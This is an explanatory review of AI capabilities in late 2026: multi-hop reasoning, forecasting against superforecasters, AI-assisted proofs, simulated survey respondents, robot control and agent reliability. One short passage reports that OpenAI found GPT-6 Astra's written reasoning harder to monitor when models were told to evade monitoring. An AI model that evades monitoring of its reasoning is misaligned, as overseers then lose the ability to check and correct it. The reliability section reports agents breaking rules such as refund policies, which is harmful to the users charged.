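In *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026) studied this dependence by training models on facts about made-up people and asking questions such as when somebody's closest friend was born. Even models that answered 97% of the questions about single facts correctly failed on the combined ones. The researchers then added training texts that combined facts about some of the people, in nine different formats. This helped with new questions about those people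 but never with questions about people who had not appeared in any such text. The models had evidently not learned a general skill of combining facts, whereas a person who understands "closest friend" and "born" would need no extra practice for each new name.

Such failures also occur when the facts are in the prompt and don't have to be recalled from training. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) tested models on prompts of seven short sentences. Three gave people's birth years, three stated that someone was born in the same year as one of those people, and the last asked for a birth year. When the answer was stated directly, every model scored at least 99.1%. When it took two steps, no model reliably beat the 33.3% expected from guessing, even with 8 billion parameters and a trillion tokens of training text. The largest transformers reached about 50% at best, and adding 500 tokens of unrelated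 text removed most of that advantage. The bottleneck in Peng's theorem can't explain these failures, because each list had only three names. The models had enough layers to carry the information but had not learned to use them for this task.

Those models are small by the standards of late 2026. In September, Subramani tested two of the largest, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol, with questions he had made up. He told them to answer immediately, and OpenAI's records showed no hidden reasoning. One question asks which chemical element has an atomic number equal to the number of letters in the surname of the inventor Belgrade's airport is named after. He lengthened the question by describing Belgrade as the last capital downstream on the Danube, then the Danube as the longest river through Ulm, and finally Ulm as Einstein's birthplace.

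| Starting point of the question | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Belgrade | 100% | 30% |
| The Danube | 70% | 0% |
| Ulm | 62% | 4% |
| Einstein's birthplace | 20% | 0% |

All four questions have the same answer, so a lucky guess is equally likely in each, and Astra's decline must come from the extra steps. The difference between 70% and 62% is too small to mean much with 50 attempts at each question, but the fall from 100% to 20% is clear. Subramani estimates that Astra can do four or five steps without writing them out when some of the facts are fairly rare, compared with two or three for Sol. He calls the test unsystematic, and these questions are among those he found most instructive of the 24. He thinks a person who knew the facts could answer any of them in under two minutes.

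Nobody outside OpenAI knows why Astra is so much better at this. The news site The Information reported that Astra is a looped transformer, which sends its intermediate results through the same layers more than once. Raschka's example is Nanbeige4.2-3B, a small open model that runs through its 22 layers twice, which gives it 44 steps of processing without storing more layers. A second pass would give a model that has just identified Helen another chance to retrieve her job from the early layers, and Subramani suspects this is what helps Astra. OpenAI has not confirmed the report. Raschka thinks it is very likely true but believes Astra's general strength comes mainly from better training methods and data.

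For most users, the simple remedy for these failures is to let the model write out its reasoning. Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, looked for signs of the final answer inside models while they were reasoning. On compositional tasks, clear signs appeared only near the end of the written text, so the written steps helped produce the answer rather than justify one the models had already settled on.

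When a model can combine more facts without writing out the steps, people have less text to check. OpenAI found Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than Sol's in tests where the models were told to evade monitoring, and attributes this partly to Astra's ability to solve problems with fewer written steps. Astra still seems to have difficulty hiding the reasoning it needs for complex tasks.

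## Can models forecast events and produce new ideas?

The fifth pair from May 2024 was that models could forecast events in restricted domains but probably couldn't come up with entirely new concepts. Forecasting is easier to check because an event eventually either happens or doesn't, while nobody has a comparable scale for how new an idea is.

### How to score a forecast

A weather service that forecasts a 70% chance of rain isn't wrong if the day stays dry. Judging the service requires many forecasts and a rule for scoring them. The usual rule is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 or 0). Forecasters use this score directly, so lower is better, whereas Rabanser and colleagues subtract it from 1, so higher is better.

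Suppose that seven of ten events happen:

| Forecast | Score on the seven that happen | Score on the other three | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% every time | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 70% every time | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| 90% every time | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.25 |
| 90% for the seven, 20% for the other three | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.02 |

The forecaster who says 90% every time is overconfident and does no better than one who always says 50%, which takes no knowledge at all. In general, if an event has probability p and the forecast is f, the expected score is

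(f − p)² + p(1 − p)

The first part is the forecaster's error. It is zero only when f equals p, so exaggerating p never improves the average score. The second part is chance, which no forecaster can reduce. Even a perfect forecaster would average 0.25 on coin tosses, but less than 0.05 on events that are 95% likely. Brier scores from different sets of questions are therefore hard to compare.

### The study behind the 2024 claim

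*Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models* (Halawi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes the system behind the original claim about forecasting. For each question, a language model wrote search queries and the system retrieved news articles. Language models then rated the articles for relevance, summarised the most relevant ones and reasoned from the summaries to a probability. The system averaged several such forecasts after trimming the extremes. One of the models was trained further on earlier outputs that had beaten the human crowd.

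The researchers tested the system on 914 yes-or-no questions from five forecasting platforms, all dated June 2023 or later, after the models' training data ended. For each simulated forecast, the system could retrieve only articles published up to the date of the forecast.

| Forecaster | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Always 50% | 0.250 |
| GPT-4 without news | 0.208 |
| The full system | 0.179 |
| Human crowd | 0.149 |
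| Average of system and crowd | 0.146 |

The system achieved about 70% of the crowd's improvement over guesswork, which scores 0.25. That was a good result for early 2024, but Bengio and the writing group were generous to say that such systems could match the combined forecasts of experts. The system did beat the crowd, by 0.240 to 0.247, on a selected 22% of forecasts. It made these early, with at least five relevant articles, on questions where the crowd was unsure. Both scores were only slightly better than guesswork.

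However, the crowd's forecasts were hard to beat. On Metaculus, one of the five platforms, the combined forecast of all users is consistently more accurate than that of the best few.

### Have models caught up with superforecasters?

ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments. It uses dataset questions, which cover figures such as share prices or economic statistics, and market questions, which come from prediction platforms. In October 2025, the institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported scores of 0.081 for superforecasters and 0.101 for the best model, GPT-4.5 (lower is better). Models were improving by about 0.016 a year, so the institute expected them to match superforecasters in late 2026.

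AI systems may have matched superforecasters a few months early. In July 2026 the institute announced in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best system, from a company called Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and combines the forecasts of several models. It was also the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions.

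"Indistinguishable" is a weaker claim than "equal". For Cassi's system the p-value was 0.41, meaning that if the system and superforecasters were equally accurate, a difference at least as large as the one observed would occur by chance 41% of the time. For the entries from xAI and Google DeepMind it was about 0.15. These systems could easily be somewhat worse than superforecasters without the test detecting it.

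The human forecasts in the comparison are also old. The superforecasters made them in 2024, and the institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* notes that the newest models had answered none of the same questions. The institute corrects for question difficulty but admits that the correction becomes less reliable with time. It planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

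Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions and so has an interest in the answer, rejected the claim of parity in *Not So Fast* and raised three specific objections. The superforecasters in the 2024 round worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts. They normally work in teams, and a randomised trial found that teams do better. Some "market questions" were actually about data, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. Systems may also be copying market prices, since GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it saw.

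Copying the market prices provided would be a good strategy on this test. Dominus (2026) calculated that by 11 August 2026, 442 ForecastBench entrants had scored worse on market questions than those prices, and none had reliably scored better. Of these entrants, the superforecasters' median and Cassi's system came closest. So the market questions don't distinguish good forecasting from good copying, whether by people or machines.

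Some evidence suggests that the systems do more than copy. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) describes a system that did worse than the consensus of prediction markets. But averaging its forecasts with the consensus gave better results than the consensus alone, which could not have happened if the system had merely copied the market price.

The best current evidence comes from live tournaments, in which people and AI systems predict the same future events at about the same time. Metaculus has run several between a team of ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best bots. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the bots' score per question relative to the professionals, where zero means a draw:

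| Season | Bot team's score |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The last difference is far from statistically significant (p = 0.935). The professionals still had an edge as individuals, since four of the ten finished above every bot. Only the best bots are this good, and a team of all 274 scored −12.08.

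Robert de Neufville, a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, wrote in 2025 that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), he thought they were close to doing so. On 20 August, a bot led the Metaculus Cup, which is open to everyone, and three of the top five were bots.

The forecasting half of the pair has therefore held up, though the best systems are now better than it suggested. They are about as good as skilled professionals on questions that have a clear answer within a few months. It is less clear whether they can advise a government on a crisis with few precedents. Good Judgment says its clients mostly bring questions of that kind, and in a small sample it hasn't found that models match superforecasters on them.

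### What counts as a new idea?

People who disagree about whether AI has had new ideas often mean different things by "new idea". The weakest sense is a new combination, which applies known methods to a problem where nobody had tried them. The stronger senses are a new method, which other people can reuse, and a new concept, which changes the questions people can ask. Before Évariste Galois introduced groups around 1830, for example, nobody could have asked which group describes the symmetries of an equation.

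Much of what AI systems have found is new in the weakest sense. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős. According to Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet*, the disproof used known tools, but applying them to this problem appears to have been new. Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's work in mathematics, said the model "did not invent something fundamentally new". Mathematicians also had to clean up the argument to make it convincing.

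Some models have also improved known mathematical results. Mathematicians had shown that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers are at most 246 apart, and Julia Stadlmann recently lowered this bound to 240. In September, OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra had helped lower it to 186. This is a large improvement, but the goal was one that people had already set.

A result from Anthropic is more unusual because nobody had asked for it. An employee told an unreleased version of Claude to try to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the points where the zeta function equals zero. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) reports that Claude failed, but raised a long-standing lower limit on the share of these points known to obey the hypothesis. Claude offered to write up the finding and recommended that a number theorist check it. Two Anthropic mathematicians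 then worked through the argument to see how it related to earlier research. Anthropic describes the outcome as extending the reach of mathematicians' ideas.

### The Navier–Stokes equations

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. For decades mathematicians could not tell whether a smooth flow in three dimensions can develop a singularity, a point where the equations break down because some quantity grows without limit. The Clay Mathematics Institute made this question one of its Millennium Prize Problems in 2000 and offered $1 million for a solution.

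OpenAI announced a Navier-Stokes proof on 8 September 2026. Quanta Magazine reports that the company's mathematicians directed 10,000 agents running on a model that the public can't use. The agents worked for 88 hours, according to The Next Web. GPT-6 Astra then took another 17 hours to put the proof into Lean. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* explains that the published result is narrower than the announcement suggested. The proof shows that a fluid initially at rest can develop a singularity. Such a fluid stays at rest unless something pushes it, so the result must concern a fluid under an outside force.

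How much of the idea came from people is disputed. Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge had been working on related problems, and they published their own proofs in Lean. *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, traces their work to a research programme that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa started. Buckmaster had also been in contact with OpenAI, which denies his account of how its project began. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) describes the underlying worry about whether researchers can safely use a laboratory's tools for unpublished work. The agents either did an enormous amount of work on someone else's idea, if they built on the human programme, or reached the result on their own within days.

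### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, limits how far the number of primes up to any given size can differ from its expected value. On 20 November 2026, Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with an unreleased version of Claude. The proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean code. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) reports that the only text released with it was a four-page note, because written versions came to more than 250,000 pages.

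A computer can correctly verify a proof of the wrong statement, for example if somebody has changed a definition. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) explains how they ruled this out within a day. Experts had already vetted the wording of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's standard mathematics library. Dozens of people compiled the code, and two separate tools confirmed that the theorem proved in the code matches the one in the library. Several independent checking programs, written in different programming languages, then accepted the proof.

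People did much more here than type a request. Alpöge is a number theorist, and he spent months guiding Claude through repeated attempts. By contrast, most of the 377 results that OpenAI released in October came from a single prompt, as Torres (2026) reports in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, citing Quanta. The Clay Institute hasn't decided whether Alpöge should get the prize. Its president, Martin Bridson, told the BBC that the rules date from before AI, according to Forshaw (2026), in *What does AI's proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?*

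Nobody knows yet whether the proof contains a new concept. One number theorist told Quanta that the argument draws on most of the number theory of the past 50 years, which suggests that it combines existing ideas on a huge scale. Others have begun to discuss what its new ideas could lead to. Lean requires authors to define every notion they use, so any new concept would probably appear in the code as a definition on which many later steps depend. But someone would have to find it and see that it is useful elsewhere, and the computer scientist Scott Aaronson expects that distilling the ideas will take years.

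In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, De Toffoli and Duede go further and argue that a proof must be something people can share, understand and gain insight from. That is a reasonable account of why mathematicians want proofs, but the theorem is no less certain if its proof lacks these qualities, and a proof that nobody understands today may still be full of new ideas.

### Is the 2024 claim refuted?

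In May 2024, most experts agreed that AI could not develop "entirely novel complex ideas". Few of them would have said this of a system that helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis. In *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, Yates (2026) thinks people will look back on the proof as the moment when AI overtook humans in perhaps the hardest kind of thinking.

One reply is that some famous problems were easier than they looked. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told Scientific American that experts and students may spend less time on a problem once it has a reputation for being hard. He was commenting on an OpenAI proof that combined methods people had already tried. Another mathematician suspected that her colleagues had made little progress on the Erdős conjecture because they believed it was true. This explains some of the results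 well, but it can't account for the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians worked on for more than a century and a half.

A better reply is that these successes come from a field where a computer can check the answer. If all 10,000 of OpenAI's agents ran for the full 88 hours, they did about 100 years of continuous work. Most of that work could be wrong without invalidating the final proof, because Lean rejects a faulty proof however convincing it sounds. As with code that automatic tests can check, a system needs to succeed only once, so pass@k matters more than the average score. Checking matters for people too. Around the time of Alpöge's announcement, another mathematician posted Alessandro Masullo's 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis, written in ordinary prose. Within hours, readers using AI models reported problems in it.

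Forecasting seems to fit this explanation. A forecaster can't check an answer and try again before the event, and the best systems have only matched people at forecasting. But this comparison is weaker evidence than it seems, because part of every Brier score is due to chance, so even a perfect forecaster might beat the professionals by only a small margin.

The games in ARC-AGI-3 come without instructions, so they test something closer to having ideas. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9%, compared with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 30.2% for Claude Opus 5. OpenAI ran Astra with two settings changed, which it says better reflects real use and wasn't aimed at this test. Those settings could account for some of the rise from 7.8%, so the three scores are not a clean comparison of the models. Even if the settings made no difference, Astra was discovering rules that a game designer had invented, and it got feedback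 on each attempt, as with Lean.

In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026), Ethan Mollick tried Claude Fable 5.2 on open-ended tasks, where no program can check the answer. He asked it to launch a business that would earn at least $20,000 a year and take no more than 20 minutes of his time a month. Claude considered 22 ideas and chose a newsletter for equipment sellers about parks and water projects that cities were planning but had not yet put out to bid. It read the public agendas of 201 local governments to produce the first issues. Mollick, who teaches entrepreneurship, would have been impressed by such a plan from a team of business students. He stopped the experiment at the demonstration stage, so nobody knows whether the business would make money. Claude estimated a 20% to 40% chance of success.

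He also asked it to recreate the poet W. H. Auden's demanding 1941 literature course in a form that people would enjoy. The first version was accurate but joyless, and the next was a children's game with bells to ring. Claude fixed each problem within minutes once Mollick pointed it out, but it didn't notice any of them itself. These are one user's impressions, and he admits that he may not have explained clearly what he wanted. Still, this weakness is what you would expect if models do best on tasks where they get feedback when they fail.

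The 2024 claim is therefore wrong about complex ideas in mathematics, at least when experts guide the system, and sometimes even when they do little more than write the prompt. It may still be right about new concepts. The Riemann proof could settle that if mathematicians extract a concept from its 17 million lines and start using it on other problems. In fields where results can't be checked mechanically, there is too little evidence to say that models can't have new ideas, and there is no agreed way to test whether they can.

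## Can models that simulate people also control robots?

In the sixth pair from May 2024, models could simulate people but could not effectively control physical robots. Later tests found more faults in the simulated people than the town had suggested, while robot control improved quickly, especially in the second half of 2026.

### A town of 25 characters

The town that Bengio and the writing group cited comes from *Generative Agents* (2023), by Joon Sung Park and colleagues at Stanford University and Google. They wrote a short biography for each of 25 characters and used ChatGPT to generate the characters' actions and dialogue. ChatGPT alone would not have retained each day's events, so Park's team added three components.

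**Memory.** A program records everything a character observes as dated sentences. The full record is too long for a prompt, so the program selects the entries with the highest score:

retrieval score = recency + importance + relevance

Each part runs from 0 to 1. Recency declines with every hour since the character last recalled the entry. The language model rates importance, with brushing one's teeth at the bottom and a break-up at the top. Relevance is the similarity in meaning between the entry and the current situation.

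**Reflection.** Two or three times a day, the model draws general conclusions from recent entries, for example that a character is devoted to his research. The program stores these conclusions as memories too.

The model plans the character's day in outline, divides the plan into hours and then into blocks of 5 to 15 minutes, and revises it when something happens.

The researchers gave one character, Isabella, the intention to hold a Valentine's Day party. Over two simulated days, 12 others heard about it through conversations, and five turned up.

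Park's team tested how believable the characters were by asking them about their memories, plans and opinions. A hundred people each watched a replay of a character's life and ranked five sets of answers. One set came from online workers who had watched the same replay and answered in character. The researchers converted the rankings into ratings like those used for chess players.

| Source of the answers | Believability rating |
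|---|---|
| All three components | 29.9 |
| No reflection | 26.9 |
| No reflection or planning | 25.6 |
| Online workers | 23.0 |
| No memory, reflection or planning | 21.2 |

Each component helped, and the full version beat the human role-players, although the researchers regarded those workers as a minimum standard rather than skilled actors. The characters still made odd mistakes. Some walked into shops that had closed, and one said that her neighbour, named Adam Smith, had written *The Wealth of Nations*.

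Believability is a weak test of simulation. The characters were fictional, so no real person existed whose behaviour they could get wrong.

### Comparing simulated people with real ones

Park and other colleagues made that comparison in *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024). An AI interviewer talked to 1,052 Americans for about two hours each. The researchers put each transcript into a language model's prompt and had the model answer questionnaires as that person. The participants filled in the same questionnaires twice, two weeks apart, because people don't always repeat their own answers.

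On the General Social Survey, a long-running American questionnaire about attitudes and behaviour, the agents matched 68.85% of their participants' answers. The participants matched 81.25% of their own earlier answers. The headline figure is the ratio of the two:

normalised accuracy = 68.85 ÷ 81.25 ≈ 0.85

So nearly a third of the agents' answers were wrong despite the accuracy score of 0.85, though many of those were on questions that people themselves answer inconsistently. Agents given only basic facts such as a person's age, sex, race and political views scored 0.71, so the long interview added 0.14 to what a model could achieve by relying on stereotypes. In economic games, where participants decided how to share or invest money, the interviews gave no significant advantage.

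Results were weaker on a wider range of tasks. In 2025, Olivier Toubia and colleagues at Columbia University compared real people with "digital twins" built from their earlier survey answers. Across 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, the correlation between people and their twins averaged only about 0.2. Detailed personal data helped the twins predict how people differed from one another, but did little to help them predict a person's exact answer or the population's average. The twins worked better for educated, wealthier and politically moderate people, so they are less useful for finding out what other groups think.

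The twins' answers also varied less than real people's. One likely reason is that predicting individuals and reproducing a population call for different answers. Suppose that 60% of a group support a policy and nothing known about the members helps predict which ones do. A model that always answers "support" correctly predicts 60% of individuals, but its simulated group is unanimous. A model that answers "support" at random 60% of the time reproduces the group's 60/40 split but correctly predicts only 52% of individuals (0.6² + 0.4²).

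Angelina Wang, Jamie Morgenstern and John Dickerson found a related distortion in a 2025 study with 3,200 participants and four models. When told to answer as a member of a demographic group, the models often sounded more like outsiders describing the group than like its members. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the training text. For example, blind people seldom mention that they are blind when they write about immigration, so a phrase such as "a blind person" mostly appears in text about blind people, much of it written by others. The models also made members of a group sound too alike.

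Simulated surveys can also be unstable. James Bisbee and colleagues (2024) had ChatGPT play American survey respondents and rate political and social groups. The average ratings were close to those in a real survey, but the results changed when the prompt was reworded slightly or run again three months later. These are failures of robustness and consistency in a skill that the 2024 pair listed as a strength.

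All these studies used models older than those available in late 2026, and newer ones may do better. For now, the evidence supports using simulated respondents to try out a questionnaire or guess the direction of an effect. In a 2024 study of 70 American survey experiments, Luke Hewitt and colleagues found a correlation of 0.85 between the effects GPT-4 predicted and the actual effects, though GPT-4 tended to exaggerate their size. Researchers still have to ask people directly to learn the opinions of a minority or of one particular person.

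### Why a body is harder to control

According to Bengio and the writing group, developers had trained language models on more than three trillion tokens of text by 2023. People had written most of that text for other reasons. No similar supply of data exists for movement. For RT-1, an early robot model, Google needed 13 robots and 17 months to collect about 130,000 demonstrations. A roboticist interviewed in Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots* says that someone usually operates the robot by remote control through the same task hundreds of times, and developers then train a model on the recordings.

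Language models can also be too slow to control a robot. Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026), in *Claude plays robotics*, estimate that keeping a legged robot upright takes about 83 commands a second. The language models they tested took 2.5 to 5 seconds to produce each command, even without reasoning first. The researchers then paused the simulation between commands to test the models without time pressure. The models still had to coordinate up to 29 joints while gravity, momentum and contact with the floor acted on all of them, and a tiny error could topple the robot. No model got a humanoid robot to stand up from the floor even once, whether by commanding its motors, writing a control program or training a separate controller.

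Contact is also hard for robot hands. A camera doesn't show how hard a key is pressing against the side of a lock, so the roboticist in *Scientific American* had expected key insertion and spreading peanut butter to require force sensors. Physical Intelligence, a San Francisco company, did both with cameras alone by training on more demonstrations. This suggests that at least part of the difficulty with contact comes from the same shortage of data.

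The variety of objects is another difficulty. A crumpled T-shirt has a different shape every time, and a robot can recognise an object without knowing how to hold it. 新智元's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4*, a Chinese report on a simulated robot competition, describes a model that correctly identified a cooking pot but grasped it awkwardly and failed to lift it. After a hint to take it by the handles, the robot lifted it steadily with both hands. The model may have known what handles are for but failed to apply that knowledge, as in the car wash example.

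### How images and instructions become movements

A vision-language-action model, or VLA, takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs movements. Developers usually start with a model trained on images and text from the internet, which can already recognise objects such as mugs, and then train it on robot demonstrations.

Google DeepMind's RT-2 (2023) output robot movements as text. Each movement was a short string of numbers representing how far the hand shifted and turned in three dimensions and how far the gripper opened. Each number's range had 256 steps. If the hand could shift up to 10 cm either way, one step was 20 cm ÷ 256, or about 0.8 mm. The robot carried out the movement, and the next camera image went back into the model.

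The largest version of RT-2 could do this only one to three times a second. Physical Intelligence's π0 (2024) outputs 50 small movements at once. On its faster robots, the arm carries out 25 of them in half a second before the model processes a new image. This lets a fairly slow model move the arm smoothly, but if a mug slips during that half-second, the planned movements don't change.

Vision-language-action models (VLAs) did far better than language models that had to steer an arm themselves. In a simulated kitchen, with tasks such as putting a plate on the stove, the best language model Berman and colleagues tested completed 5.5% of tasks, and several completed none. When the researchers put a language model in charge of a VLA, the combination generally did worse than the VLA alone, because the language model sometimes overruled good movements. The strongest language models helped on tasks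 that the VLA couldn't do by itself.

### Language models at the controls

Those results date from July 2026, and general-purpose models have become much better at controlling robots since. GPT-6 Astra came out in September. *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (Williams, 2026) describes how, within days, an OpenAI employee had it paint the Golden Gate Bridge from a reference picture with a cheap robot arm. The painting took five rounds of attempts.

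Astra looks less capable in repeated trials. 机器之心's *机器人领域的OpenAI，竟然是OpenAI自己？* (2026) reports that it put a red block into a bowl in 19 of 20 attempts, but fitted a round puzzle piece into its recess in only 2 of 20. The puzzle piece has to be placed exactly, while the block can land anywhere in the bowl. Astra chose only where the arm's gripper should go, and conventional software calculated the joint angles. When somebody had it control a four-legged robot's walking directly, at 50 commands a second, it was too slow and lasted five seconds.

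The robotics company XDOF runs a broader test, Ember-0, in which a real two-armed robot attempts 16 tasks 30 times each. Astra succeeded in 19.6% of attempts. Two months later, its successor GPT-6.2 Astra reached 41.2%, according to 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026). The newer model tied a knot in a rope and spread out a T-shirt. Earlier models had failed to spread out the T-shirt in all 143 valid attempts.

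Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes a test in which models control a simulated humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. For each of ten tasks, a model gets five practice attempts and may keep only the notes and code it writes. It then makes ten scored attempts, each in a new room with different lighting and task details. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts, Claude Fable 5.2 in 43 and GPT-6.2 Sol in 41.

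Four tasks account for 40 of Astra's 61 successes. It succeeded every time at playing a melody on a toy piano, adding a number on an abacus, fitting parts onto a cart from a conveyor and walking to a goal. Every other model also always succeeded at walking to the goal. Astra succeeded in 21 of 60 attempts at the other six tasks. All the models together got five dishes into the dishwasher rack in 90 attempts, and none got any laundry into the washing machine. The tests were simulated, so the scores leave out any extra difficulty from real motors, worn parts and imperfect cameras.

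Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that the best language model finishes about one in ten of the hardest tasks on RoboDojo-RC, a benchmark that uses real robots. Counting failed attempts, each completed task takes 30 minutes and costs $115 in model use, or about three minutes and $11.50 per attempt. Playground, which sells robot evaluations, calculates that the best model would finish nine in ten of these tasks within a year if progress continued at the pace since September, but about a quarter at the average pace of the past two years. The higher projection is based on only three months of progress, and much of the recent gain came from two models released eight days apart.

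### From the factory to the home

Google DeepMind announced its newest VLA, Gemini Robotics 2.5, on 10 November 2026. The most detailed figures come from 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026):

| Task | Earlier model | Gemini Robotics 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Close the lid of a toolbox | 0% | 93% |
| Take down a hanging mug and put it on a table | 29% | 75% |
| Sweep rubbish into a dustpan with a brush | 0% | 52% |

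The model also controlled Apollo 2, a humanoid robot made by the American company Apptronik, on Mercedes-Benz production lines in Kecskemét, Hungary, and Sindelfingen, Germany. The robot picked metal brackets out of bulk bins in the order the line needed them and placed each in the right container. Another Gemini model tracked the job while Gemini Robotics 2.5 moved the arms and hands. The success rate was 96%, but 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) notes that Google did not disclose how many attempts were made, how long they took or how fast the line was running.

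More attempts give a more precise estimate of the robot's success rate. If it succeeded in 24 of 25 attempts, its true success rate could plausibly be from 80% to nearly 100%. With 960 successes in 1,000 attempts, the range would be about 95% to 97%. Even a true rate of 96% means one failure in 25, which may be too many for an assembly line.

A factory is also an unusually easy place for a robot, since the bins, brackets and containers are known beforehand. Apptronik's chief executive, Jeff Cardenas, said the model improved markedly after a few weeks of further training and lost little performance on the real line (宋, 2026, *谷歌，上线最强机器人模型*). This is good evidence that developers can prepare a robot for one job, but not that it could start another without preparation.

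Some of the best evidence on how robots perform in unfamiliar surroundings comes from Physical Intelligence, which tested its π0.5 model in April 2025 in homes that were not in the training data. Wheeled robots with two arms put dishes in the sink, picked up clothes and wiped up spills. The training data included about 400 hours of robots doing household tasks in roughly 100 other homes. The robots had trouble with unfamiliar drawer handles and cabinets that were hard to open, and sometimes an arm blocked the camera's view of the spill it was supposed to wipe. Apart from these problems with grip and vision, the model could also open and close the same drawer repeatedly while putting things away.

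Later that year the company reported that a newer model had folded laundry in an unfamiliar home for more than two hours without interruption. The model had trained intensively on folding, which may explain the contrast with the humanoid test, where general-purpose models had five practice attempts and never got any laundry into the machine. Both results come from the developer's own trials and don't show how a robot would perform over months in a household with children and pets.

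The claim that models "cannot yet effectively control physical robots" is no longer true in general. A vision-language-action (VLA) model can do a rehearsed job in a factory, and a general-purpose language model can do some simple tasks with a real arm and no demonstrations. The claim still holds for general housework, especially with soft objects, tight fits or an unfamiliar kitchen. It also holds for balance and walking when a language model has to command the joints itself, because language models are still far too slow to make the fast corrections required. Robots that work well leave those corrections to a separate controller.

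## Has reliability improved as fast as ability?

Every skill in the six pairs from 2024 has improved since then, several greatly. Reliability has improved more slowly and less evenly. Rabanser and colleagues provide the most detailed evidence, using twelve measures to show which parts of reliability have improved and which haven't.

### Fifteen models on two benchmarks

The researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 (Claude 3 Haiku) and May 2026 (Gemini 3.5 Flash). Each model worked as an agent on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 questions for a general assistant, and answering them may require browsing the web, opening files and combining several facts. The other was the airline part of τ-bench, cut down to the 26 tasks without known errors. Every agent attempted every task five times, at a temperature of zero where the model supported that setting.

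The researchers then made conditions harder. GPT-4o wrote five paraphrases of each task in the style of a hurried user, such as "population of capital of the country w/ eiffel tower?" A program disrupted 20% of tool calls with timeouts, server errors and similar faults. In other runs, the researchers changed date formats and the names of data fields. After each task, the agent rated its confidence from 0 to 100. GPT-4o also searched the logs for rule violations, such as refunding the wrong amount.

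The researchers publish the scores in Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*:

| Measure | Least accurate agent | Most accurate agent | Range of all 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 17% | 80% | 17–80% |
| Overall reliability | 0.69 | 0.85 | 0.69–0.87 |
| Calibration | 0.36 | 0.80 | 0.36–0.93 |
| Tasks without a broken rule | 67% | 99% | 67–99% |
| Outcome consistency | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.55–0.87 |
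| Discrimination | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.54–0.75 |
| Robustness to paraphrase | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.76–0.96 |
| Robustness to tool faults | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.81–1.00 |

Calibration and rule-following have clearly improved in recent models, but wrong charges and refunds are still the most common violation on τ-bench. For nine of the 15 agents, the average severity of violations was above 0.5, the weight for a medium violation.

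Consistency is still a problem. With five runs, a task on which the agent succeeds four times scores 0.36, and one on which it succeeds three times scores 0.04. The most accurate agent scored 0.85, so it had mixed results on between 16% and 23% of tasks. The least accurate agent scored nearly as well because it fails so consistently. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models can find more ways to attempt a task. Agents tended to choose the same kinds of actions on each run but in a different order.

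Discrimination, or how well an agent's stated confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones, hasn't improved consistently. The most accurate agent scores 0.54, where chance would give 0.50. One-fifth of its answers are wrong, and its stated confidence gives users almost no help in finding them.

Paraphrasing hurt performance more than broken tools did, and it reduced the most accurate agent's successes by about a tenth. Rabanser and colleagues find it counterintuitive that agents cope better with technical faults, but their fault test was mild. In their published pseudocode, the program retries a disrupted call up to three times before the agent sees an error, with a 30%, 50% and then 70% chance of recovery. Only about 10% of the faults (0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3) reach the agent, which is about 2% of all calls.

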